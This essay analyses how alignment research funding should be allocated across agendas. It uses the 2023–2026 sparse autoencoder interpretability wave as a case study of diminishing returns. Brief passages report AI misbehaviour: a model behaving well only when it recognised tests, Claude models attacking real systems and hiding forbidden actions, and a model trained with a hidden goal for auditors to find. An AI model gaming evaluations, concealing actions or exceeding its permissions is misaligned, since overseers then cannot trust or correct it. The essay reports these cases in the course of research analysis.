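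Suppose step 3 gives a β between 0.3 and 0.6 for an agenda that averages 8 units per million dollars. The next million would then yield between 2.4 and 4.8 units. If the alternative yields 3 units per million, this range is too wide to show which option is better, and the comparison of proposals in step 4 matters most. If it yields 6, the funder can move new money there without waiting for a better estimate of β.

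When the evidence is evenly balanced, the funder can learn more by choosing at random among the agenda's proposals close to the cutoff. Which of these projects get money will then be unrelated to their quality, so the difference in results between the funded and unfunded groups after two or three years is a direct estimate of what the marginal grant achieved.

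## The sparse autoencoder research wave, 2023 to 2026

Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is a good test case for these methods. Many people took it up within about two years, and in 2025 one of the leading teams publicly suggested that the field had put too much into it.

As a language model processes text, it turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers want to read the model's concepts from these numbers, but a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network can hold more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons, called a direction. This works as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

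### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to undo the mixing. It approximates an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each d is a direction, and each z, called a latent, measures how strongly that direction is present. An encoder calculates the latents from x, and a decoder multiplies them by their directions and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts, over millions of activations, to reduce

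‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|),

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises active latents, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, the SAE could use every direction at once, and there would be little reason for any single direction to mean something.

The dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) turned activations of 2,304 numbers in the small open model Gemma-2-2B into 73,728 latents, of which about 80 to 320 were active at a time. To find out what a latent means, researchers collect passages that activate it strongly and ask a language model to suggest a label.

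The older alternative is a linear probe, which researchers train on labelled examples to detect one chosen concept from a weighted sum of the activations. An SAE needs no labels, so it might reveal a goal that nobody thought to look for. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, writes that many people saw SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that relies on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes.

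### From first results to many variants

In 2023, two groups, one of them at Anthropic, trained SAEs on small language models and found latents that activated on recognisable things such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024, researchers trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released a large collection of SAEs for its open Gemma models.

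*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight new versions of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that appeared between October 2023 and December 2024, two of them on the same day. Many differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold. Matryoshka SAEs train dictionaries of several sizes nested inside one another. Researchers could join in with little equipment. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, trained each of their SAEs on one graphics processor in about 12 hours.

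The usual evidence for a new version was that it reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. There were early signs that this wasn't enough. Bushnaq (2024) warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activations at a single layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought people outside the field missed this partly because nearly all papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small.

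Nanda and colleagues, whose team at DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs, came to regret relying on reconstruction error. They write that in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, they learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. They lowered the reconstruction error, but it stayed well above zero, and they didn't know what the improvement would let anyone do.

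### Tests against simple methods

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported a test on a task developers care about, detecting when a user intends harm. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tried them on 3,850 others from different sources.

They expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely than a linear probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They found the opposite:

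- A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the new data, it gave the harmful one a higher score about 99.9 percent of the time.
- A detector that used a single latent couldn't even fit the training data.
- Detectors with about 20 latents fitted the training data but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data.
- Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data helped, but closed only about half the gap.

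The SAEs discarded useful information, which was part of the problem. On familiar test data, a linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.002 lower than one trained on the raw activations. On the new data, the difference was 0.04 to 0.05.

The SAEs helped the team find a flaw in the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected the flaw before comparing the methods, so the linear probes also benefited from this discovery.

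Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic research on SAEs, a decision they wouldn't have made on the basis of this experiment alone. Other groups had also reported disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and Apollo Research had found that linear probes detected deception better than SAEs did. Smith and colleagues speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs.

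Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to checking whether one statement follows from another. They measured what SAEs add to the tools researchers already have. For each dataset, they chose the best of five ordinary methods using validation data, kept separate from the test data. They then added SAE probes to the list, chose again, and checked whether the test score improved.

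With plenty of data, this procedure chose an SAE for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. SAEs didn't help on average when data were scarce, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. They were also often less robust to a change in the data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, but it didn't respond to the French phrase at all and scored only 0.64 on French test sentences, where guessing would score 0.5.

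Several early successes disappeared when the researchers improved the ordinary methods. SAE probes that used only the last word or word fragment of each prompt beat the ordinary methods on 2.2 percent of datasets. The share rose to 19.6 percent when SAE probes could use the whole prompt, but fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes could too. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a similarly weak comparison may explain why an earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAEs, although that study's single dataset may also have suited SAEs.

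In a post about the paper, its first authors, Subhash and Josh, say they really wanted SAEs to win. They still found SAEs considerably more convenient for spotting faults in datasets because the software and labels already existed, though ordinary probes eventually found the same faults.

### Whether SAEs find a model's real concepts

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from a known list. They placed 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were active much more often than others, as in real models. The researchers then tested whether four kinds of SAE could find the directions.

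All four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, normally a sign of success, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Missing the rare directions could be serious for safety, since a dangerous goal might rarely be active.

In an easier version, where every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the 3,200 directions and BatchTopK recovered only 3, so the choice of SAE can matter a great deal.

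Korznikov and colleagues then returned to real models and found that ordinary SAEs and versions with part of the SAE held at or near random values had surprisingly similar scores.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

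The partly random SAEs still learned a good deal, so the comparison is weaker evidence against trained SAEs than it first appears. In one version, training could turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point and could change the encoder without restriction. The results still show that a high score on these tests is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, though they don't prove that trained SAEs find nothing real.

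In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection, and found two unfit for use. At some settings, both gave an SAE a worse score the longer it trained. Chanin also trained four similar versions of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, starting from different random values. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different version scored best in each of the three rounds of training.

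Chanin points out that unreliable tests lead researchers to put effort into changes that only appear to help and to overlook changes that do help. Overlooking real improvements can make an agenda look saturated when it is still making progress.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) found that SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million activations generally reconstructed almost as well as SAEs trained on 500 million. These are diminishing returns to training data, which are different from diminishing returns to research effort.

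Even returns to data depend on the measure. For one kind of SAE, the share of latents that closely matched those of the version trained on 500 million activations rose from 2 percent with 5 million activations to 29 percent with 50 million. Ten times as much data produced more than 14 times as many matches, an elasticity of about 1.16, so returns were increasing over this range. A match shows only that two SAEs learned the same thing, which isn't necessarily useful. The practical lesson is that some SAEs could be much cheaper to train, but a funder can infer little from that about what another year of work by SAE researchers would add.

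### The case for SAEs

Marks argued that the probing experiments were a poor test. Even a perfect SAE, with a latent for every concept in the model, might not beat an ordinary linear probe on new data. Restricting a detector to a few latents helps only if its target is a simple combination of a few concepts, and harmful intent may not be. If it isn't, the failure is more evidence of the limits of interpretability for this kind of task than of a problem with SAEs. Marks thought researchers had been bad at judging which tasks interpretability had a realistic chance of helping with.

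A member of the DeepMind team replied that anyone who defends SAEs as practical tools should expect them to work on practical tasks such as detecting harmful intent. A slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but the gap was large enough to suggest that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Several other failed applications and recurring flaws in SAEs also contributed to the team's change of mind.

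Marks would rather test SAEs on problems where nobody can collect the right labels. Suppose a model learns to guess people's professions from their biographies, but all the doctors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women. Nobody can tell from this data whether the model relies on profession or gender. With an SAE, a researcher can look for latents about gender and switch them off. Marks and colleagues had used SAEs successfully on a task of this kind, but deleting gendered words was later found to work well too. Marks accepts that this weakens the evidence but still thinks the general argument is sound. Another commenter doubted that the problem would often arise, because people willing to put so much effort into interpretability could usually create better data instead.

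Researchers agree more widely that SAEs help people discover things they weren't looking for. Nanda and colleagues call them a powerful tool for this. Researchers have used them to show that a model plans ahead and represents whether it knows facts about a particular person or thing. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others used SAEs to help find it. But simple methods also do well here. Marks notes that searching the training data by meaning was another good way to find the hidden goal.

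Some of the flaws can be reduced, including feature absorption, where other latents take over part of a concept that should have its own latent. Smith and colleagues found Matryoshka SAEs encouraging because a fairly small change to the training objective had substantially reduced this problem. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, however, Matryoshka SAEs were among the three kinds that recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions.

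Work on SAEs has continued. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and introduces a "turn-averaged" version from the company's fellowship programme.

### The move to other methods

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues explained that their team had deprioritised SAEs because the technique didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's investment. In one of their examples, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests. The model had become good at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers weakened this awareness by subtracting a direction from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda and colleagues now advise researchers to try the simplest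 methods first and to design new ones only when those fail.

A more direct rival to SAEs appeared in May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Like SAEs, this method is trained for accurate reconstruction and needs no labels for what the activations mean, but it produces a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of latents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that older tools such as SAEs taught the company a great deal, but that their outputs still need interpretation.

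The new method helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Its descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. In a separate test, AI agents had to find out why a model was misaligned. Agents with the new method did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

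Natural language autoencoders also have serious weaknesses. They often invent details, so users have to look for recurring themes and confirm them in other ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used SAE latents for some of these checks and found that the two methods generally agreed. The new method doesn't clearly need fewer computing resources than SAEs, since it requires one full copy of the model under study and part of another. Its returns to training also diminish, since the share of variation it explained grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

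Other researchers are questioning whether SAEs were necessary. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known confusing neurons. Cammarata instead blames weak tools and ordinary design faults in an early image model. With better designs and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. If this also holds for language models, researchers can study neurons directly without training a second network to untangle them.

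Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) summarises related evidence from Goodfire that cutting the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. However, testingthewaters cautions that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' private designs. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. Such attention could draw many people to the topic before anyone has properly compared the approach with simple methods, as happened with SAEs.

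In Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved "lens" that reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers using one linear map per layer. In December, Lindsey announced new priorities that moved the company's interpretability team away from breaking models down into interpretable components, the purpose of SAEs. The team now puts more effort into tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, because Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

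### Which explanation fits the evidence

Disappointing results could mean that returns to extra effort had fallen, that SAEs were never as promising as people believed, or that something better had come along. Each explanation has some support.

The most direct evidence of falling returns is a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues of the eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Subhash and Josh add that newer designs reconstructed activations better but didn't consistently improve on most of SAEBench's practical tasks. Smith and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale when they tried retraining their SAEs from scratch and several ways of fine-tuning them, and found little difference in the results.

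This evidence is limited because a design's publication date doesn't measure how much work went into it, and the test may have been too crude to detect modest progress. Chanin found that a test based on the same 113 datasets was the most reliable one available. But when it used 16 latents, as in the main comparison of designs, it gave a different winner among similar SAEs in each of three rounds of training.

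A flat trend also isn't the same as a falling one. If SAEs from December 2024 were no better at probing than those from October 2023, most of the gains may have come from the first paper, or there may have been no gains to make. The second explanation is more convincing for probing, because linear probes beat even the best SAEs. Early SAEs did offer something new for discovery, but these studies don't measure whether later ones were better at it.

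There is stronger evidence that the whole returns curve was lower than people believed. Researchers were already using linear probes in 2016, but before 2025 the field had not compared them with SAEs carefully enough to see that probes already did better. Crowding can't explain the gap, because it would have been just as large if only five people had ever worked on SAEs. The same is true of the failure to recover rare directions in artificial data.

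How much lower the curve is depends on why SAEs failed. Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons and think more than one probably applies. If the SAEs learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, better SAEs could close the gap. But if harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, even a perfect SAE wouldn't help much.

Better substitutes for SAEs matter more in the later years of this period. Natural language autoencoders are an alternative to SAEs for discovery and auditing, where SAEs had their best results. They didn't exist in 2023 or 2024, so they aren't evidence that researchers were wrong to work on SAEs then. Nobody has published the cost per useful finding for the two methods, so it is also unclear whether natural language autoencoders are cheaper. Reading neurons directly could be much cheaper if Cammarata is right.

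Anthropic's latest change of direction fits a fourth explanation, that other work has become more urgent, so it is weak evidence on whether returns to SAE research had fallen.

### Was the field over-invested?

The field over-invested in SAEs if the last few people working on them would have achieved more elsewhere. This can happen even if nobody new joined the agenda, because people lowered their expectations of SAEs.

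Suppose, as earlier, that the next person to join an agenda with x people adds w/(10 + x) units of value. A funder believes there is a 20 percent chance that SAEs will make models broadly readable, in which case w is 100. Otherwise they will be a useful tool for finding faults, and w is 5. The expected value of w is 24. If one more person would add 0.3 units in the best alternative, the funder should support 70 people on SAEs.

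Suppose disappointing tests reduce the chance of the best outcome to 2 percent. The expected weight falls to 6.9, and the right number of people falls to 13. With 70 people still at work, the next one would add only 0.09 units, compared with 0.69 for the first. The agenda is now saturated, but the funder wasn't wrong to support 70 people before the tests.

Smith and colleagues thought the large investment in SAEs made most sense while people hoped that SAEs would transform interpretability, and that this hope had faded. They still thought some researchers should work on SAEs, but with less effort on small improvements in reconstruction and more on understanding why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

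Their judgement deserves some weight because it went against their own earlier work. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-wrote the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the two main negative results on probing are not fully independent. The later papers by Korznikov and colleagues and by Chanin come from different groups, but they mostly show that the usual measures of success were unreliable.

Arb Research's head counts still showed more people working on sparse coding than on control eight months after DeepMind's announcement. This is consistent with over-investment but doesn't prove it.

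The wave may also have helped later work. Kantamneni and Marks later helped develop natural language autoencoders, and Engels joined Nanda in arguing for DeepMind's new approach. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers look up the meanings of SAE latents, now hosts demonstrations of natural language autoencoders and of Anthropic's lens. Tests of probing don't measure these benefits. But the same people might have developed the newer methods sooner if they had spent less time on SAEs.

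Overall, DeepMind's guess is probably right about attempts to improve reconstruction, which used a great deal of effort and brought little measurable benefit on practical tasks. It is much less certain for the use of SAEs in discovery and auditing. Four kinds of data would help to settle the matter:

1. The most that SAEs could achieve. In artificial data, researchers know the true directions and can build a perfect SAE, as Chanin did to check the benchmarks. They could compare it with a linear probe on unfamiliar data. If the perfect SAE wins easily, better SAEs are worth pursuing for this purpose. If it doesn't, Marks is right that probing was the wrong test.
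2. Progress at discovery. Researchers could train the best SAE designs from each year on the same model, several times each, and give them to auditors who have a fixed time to find a hidden goal. Suppose the number of SAE researchers doubled each year, while the auditors' success rate rose from 40 to 55 and then to 58 percent. That would be good evidence of falling returns.
3. What SAEs add now. One group of auditors could use natural language autoencoders, linear probes and a search of the training data, while a second group used the same tools plus SAEs. Any difference between the groups would show whether SAEs still have something to contribute.
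4. What the researchers would otherwise have done. DeepMind's team could compare its useful results per person before and after it changed direction. The comparison would be imperfect, because AI models also became more interesting to study over the same period, and Nanda and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for the change.

The fourth is the hardest to collect and the most important, because work that improves SAEs could still be a poor use of researchers' time if they have something more valuable to do.

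## Which reason supports spreading alignment funding

People who want a varied set of alignment agendas seldom say whether they are worried about diminishing returns, risk, or every approach to a problem failing at once. We can usually tell which concern an argument rests on by using the three earlier tests to check whether it would still hold under certainty, perfect correlation or a tiny budget.

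### Krakovna's portfolio

*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) started from the problem that safety researchers had to make assumptions about the systems they were trying to protect people from, because nobody had built those systems yet. Researchers who expected future AI to resemble existing AI could run experiments, while those who didn't worked more on theory. Researchers also disagreed about whether to specify human values directly or have AI learn them from feedback, and whether to expect one unified agent or many separately trained parts.

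Krakovna considers a line of research worthwhile if it covers a reasonable assumption that other researchers have left out. She gave the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

Krakovna's main argument was that a varied portfolio makes it more likely that at least some researchers are right. A risk-neutral funder wants that too if one success is enough, although Krakovna's talk of hedging bets and not putting all the eggs in one basket sounds like risk aversion. The argument doesn't require any agenda to be crowded, but it fails if outcomes are certain or if all the assumptions are true or false together. A small donor who accepts it doesn't need to split a gift, but should look for an assumption that nobody has covered.

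A funder can't cover every combination. Three questions with three possible answers each give 27, and some are much more plausible than others, so the funder still has to estimate which gaps are worth the money.

### Uncorrelated bets when money is abundant

A newer argument comes from effective altruists who expect AI safety to have more money than it can easily spend. They argue that as money goes from scarce to abundant, the main danger shifts from funding the wrong projects to overlooking good ones that don't fit funders' usual tests. They want funders to make many small, weakly correlated grants, review them after 6 to 12 months, and expand the ones that work. They also want the grants to reflect different world views as well as different techniques. Projects could range from citizens' assemblies to training that gives AI a stable disposition to care about people.

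This argument relies mainly on risk aversion, since its supporters would accept a lower typical return from a project that works in a wider range of futures. That reason no longer applies if outcomes are certain or perfectly correlated. The small grants also help the funder learn, which can be worthwhile on a modest budget if other funders act on the results.

A large funder who maximises expected value will spread money across projects when returns fall as each project gets more. Supporters of spreading money for robustness contrast their approach with maximising expected value, which they think concentrates money on a few projects. If money is abundant, though, they could drop the appeal to robustness and still recommend many of the same grants.

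But low correlation isn't enough to justify a grant. In the earlier example with two teams, a second team on the leading agenda raised the chance of success by 8 percentage points. An independent project with a 1 percent chance of success would raise it by only 0.6 points. Short deadlines, which supporters give as a reason to diversify, also limit how much funders can learn. If two years remain, funders have time for two to four rounds of review.

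### The reasons large funders give

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which explains the company's contribution to the Alignment Project in February 2026, gives a reason close to Krakovna's. OpenAI argues that the field needs "uncorrelated work" outside the leading companies because nobody knows which approaches will last, and today's dominant methods may not scale. It adds that companies are better placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can pursue ideas that don't fit a company's plans. This second reason would hold even if we knew which approaches would last, because each group should still do what it does comparatively well.

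The 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) address two stages of AI development. Some methods may control agents of roughly human ability but fail against a system that can outwit its overseers, so the foundation also wanted work that might scale to superintelligence. Even a funder certain that both stages will come should fund both kinds of work, because success at the first stage doesn't remove the need for success at the second.

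The foundation seems to have requested alternatives to SAEs because the area was crowded, since it described SAEs as the most widely studied approach. That reason would still apply if funders knew how well each approach would work, or if all the approaches were certain to succeed or fail together, but not if the SAE agenda were much smaller. Doubts about the approach may also have contributed, since the foundation noted that interpretability methods had rarely outperformed methods that don't look inside a model.

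The foundation set a high bar for entirely new approaches, even though it took seriously the possibility that no current approach would align superintelligence. This suggests that it wasn't mainly trying to cover every possibility, although it may have set the bar high because it found such proposals hard to judge. It was also willing to spend substantially more than the planned $40 million if the applications were good enough, as we would expect from a funder with a quality threshold.

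The UK AI Security Institute deliberately chose areas for the Alignment Project that it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates". If other funders have underrated an area, the marginal value of funding it can be high even if returns don't diminish. This gives a funder with any budget a reason to fund underrated areas, but not a reason to divide its money among them.

UK AISI also argues that alignment needs tools and perspectives from many disciplines. This can support funding complements or rival bets, depending on the projects. The grants in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* include both kinds. The non-profit LawZero is developing Scientist AI, an alternative design meant to be safe from the start. A group of economists is studying rules and incentives that developers could combine with many designs.

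Resolution's founders give several reasons for pursuing many agendas. They describe a portfolio of bets that could all fail, but where any one success would increase confidence in alignment. They also expect partial success in one area to fill gaps in another. For example, theories of learning might show when to intervene in a model's training, and oversight methods might show what to change. Finally, they want agendas to share the cost of security and automation, which is a reason to put many of them in one organisation.

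| Argument | Main ground | Outcomes certain | Perfect correlation | Tiny budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna: cover different assumptions | One success is enough | Fails | Fails | Fund one gap |
| Uncorrelated bets | Risk aversion and learning | Fails | Fails | Learning may survive |
| OpenAI: dominant methods may not scale | One success is enough | Fails | Fails | Fund one gap |
| Open Philanthropy: look beyond SAEs | Crowding | Survives | Survives | Fund one alternative |
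| UK AISI: fund underrated areas | Other funders' mistakes | Survives | Survives | Fund the best one |
| Resolution: areas fill each other's gaps | Complements | Survives | Survives | Fund the bottleneck |

### Where the reasons lead to different grants

A funder might spread alignment funding because returns fall within an agenda, because one success may be enough, or because the funder is averse to risk about the total good done. These reasons often support the same grants, but they can support different ones when circumstances change. The table compares them.

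| Situation | Falling returns | One success is enough | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The budget doubles | Add agendas that were just below the threshold | Add agendas with different assumptions | May keep the same proportions |
| Two agendas share an assumption | Fund both if their marginal values justify it | Favour the stronger | Favour the stronger |
| A donor is small | Choose the highest marginal value | Choose the most valuable gap | Little reason to split |
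| A young agenda is below its threshold | Fund it properly or wait | Fund it properly if it covers a gap | Avoid thin grants that protect against nothing |
| An agenda proves weaker | Cut it until its marginal value recovers | Cut it and value independent rivals more | Cut it, but perhaps keep some as insurance |

The budget is quite likely to grow a lot. *AI safety philanthropic capital* models future funding from the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and from the wealth of Anthropic's founders. In its central case, funding from both sources jumps in 2028.

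Under the three curves of falling returns used earlier, if the budget doubles from $60 million to $120 million, agenda A's funding rises from $43.3 million to $80 million, B's rises from $16.7 million to $35 million, and C gets its first $5 million.

Suppose that A and B are rival routes to one goal. A's central assumption has a 50 percent chance of being true, and B's has an independent 30 percent chance. If an agenda's assumption is true, it succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−x/20) when given x million dollars. A funder with $15 million should give it all to A. A funder with $30 million should give $23.5 million to A and $6.5 million to B, and split any further money equally. By contrast, the risk-averse funder in the earlier coin-flip example would keep the same 61 to 39 split at any budget.

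Resolution's research areas differ, but its founders expect most of their impact to come from successfully automating research, so many of the areas will suffer if automation fails. A funder who wants protection against that failure should support some work elsewhere, while one concerned only with diminishing returns can judge each area by what another dollar would add.

Small donors don't need to spread their money to be useful. In July 2023, according to Manifund, two of its grantmakers gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, its first funding, and $25,000 to the independent researcher Joseph Bloom. The recipients later worked together on widely used interpretability tools. When the agenda was young, either falling returns or a search for new approaches could have justified these grants. Two years later, a donor looking for the best marginal project might still have chosen a sparse autoencoder tool,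 but one who wanted to cover a neglected assumption would probably have funded something else.

For a young agenda, the size of a grant can matter more than the reason for making it. The Alignment Project gave each project at most £1 million, which can pay for a small academic team but not for an agenda that needs ten people and a large computing budget. Coefficient Giving can make larger first grants, such as the initial $10 million it gave to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

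Bad news about one agenda also affects its rivals differently depending on the reason for spreading funding. Suppose agenda A's chance of success falls from 40 to 10 percent. If one success is enough, an independent rival now matters 90 percent of the time instead of 60 percent, so its marginal value rises by half. If the agendas' values simply add up, the rival's returns at each level of funding stay the same, and it gets more money only because A should get less. If A's chance fell because an assumption failed, and the rival depends on the same assumption, the rival should lose money too.

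### The case that falling returns do most of the work

Large funders seem to be using up their best options. One commentator on AI safety philanthropy estimated in 2026 that AI safety non-profits were spending about $1 billion a year. The commentator thought the remaining opportunities were good, but several times worse than the average, and that doubling the spending would roughly halve marginal value again.

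These guesses are consistent with each other. On the repaired logarithmic curve, V = a ln(1 + x/s), average value is three times marginal value when spending is about 16 times s. Doubling spending from that level would lower marginal value by 48 percent. A single person made the guesses, so their consistency doesn't show that they are right.

In lukeprog's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving argues that a shortage of staff leaves money unspent. The writer Scott Alexander replied with five organisations that could absorb another $10 million. The grantmaker answered that some organisations could use more money productively, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's threshold on the current margin. This is some evidence of falling returns in practice.

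The same answer included several other explanations for why an opportunity might be unfunded. An organisation might want money from other funders to preserve its independence, have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting for someone to assess it. These can all happen without falling returns, so an unfunded opportunity is weak evidence that the agenda is saturated.

A larger problem is that most of this evidence concerns the whole field. Resolution's founders say it is hard to spend more money because too few experienced researchers can join founding teams. If every agenda has this shortage, moving money among agendas won't solve it. A funder might do better to train founders, save the money, or buy computing power for AI systems to do safety research. Falling returns support spreading money only if they fall faster when it goes to one agenda than when it goes to several.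 The SAE wave is at best mixed evidence that they do.

### The case that doubt does most of the work

On the other hand, the alignment field can seem too small for anyone to have exhausted it. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) estimated annual spending at hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and roughly $100 million to $500 million on safety. Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist at UK AISI, called alignment "under-resourced" in Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

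Applications to the Alignment Project also suggest that good projects remain. The project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Some of the other 41 may have been rejected for quality, but OpenAI described its contribution as paying for more projects that reviewers had already judged good.

Coefficient Giving is encouraging its strongest grantees to expand. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control among other agendas. They would have little reason to do this if they thought additional money for the group would achieve almost nothing.

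However, large grants also save staff time. By lukeprog's estimate, a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, or about $600,000 a week. If money would otherwise sit unused, a $50,000 grant that takes a week to assess must do 12 times as much good per dollar as the usual grant to be an equally good use of that week. A funder short of staff may therefore make large grants even when returns fall.

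The comparison with total AI spending doesn't show how quickly returns fall either. An under-resourced agenda has a high marginal value, but that value may drop sharply after a few grants. On the repaired curve, how quickly returns fall depends on the agenda's funding relative to s, which includes useful work from outside the agenda.

People disagree about how much useful alignment work comes from outside the dedicated safety community. University and company researchers study robustness and ways to train AI on human preferences, which may help with alignment. Sceptics argue that the core problems need people deliberately trying to solve them. One sceptic guessed that the safety community did about 70 percent of the useful work.

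If we treat the remaining 30 percent as s, the share of work done by outsiders, doubling the community's resources would lower marginal value by 41 percent. If outsiders did 90 percent, it would fall by only 9 percent. The calculation is crude, since a unit of outside work may not help every agenda equally, but it shows why the disagreement matters. More outside work makes marginal value fall more slowly as the community spends more, but it also lowers the value of the next dollar.

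If each extra dollar to an agenda achieved as much as the last, a risk-neutral funder who was uncertain about the agendas would still fund only the one with the higher expected value. Uncertainty supports spreading only with a further premise, such as that one success is enough, that a trial would improve later grants, or that the funder dislikes risk in the total outcome.

The claim that one success is enough is plausible for rival tests for deception, but less so for training, monitoring and control, because a developer would probably want to use all three. Greater uncertainty about which agenda will work therefore doesn't automatically strengthen the case for spreading funding.

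### How the size of the funder affects the answer

Suppose an agenda has $20 million and s is $10 million. Another $1 million lowers its marginal value by 3 percent, so a small funder can treat marginal value as constant. A $50 million grant instead would lower it by 63 percent. That drop would be less than 10 percent only if s were more than $430 million.

A funder of Coefficient Giving's size therefore has to consider falling returns when it puts tens of millions of dollars into one agenda. Falling returns probably justify most of the spreading it does, while differences in assumptions help it choose among agendas with similar marginal values. For a small donor, doubts about the leading agendas can affect which one to support but seldom justify splitting the gift. Risk aversion seems the least important reason, because much of what funders call hedging is an attempt to secure at least one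 success.

Better evidence could change this judgement. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments rose about sixfold from 2024 to 2026, so independent reviewers could compare the weakest grants from each year without knowing which year they came from. If the weakest 2026 grants were just as good, returns would seem to diminish less than the first side believes, though better tools or researchers might have offset a decline. If quality fell in only a few agendas, the case for spreading would be stronger. If it fell in all of them, the funder should look for a shortage they share.

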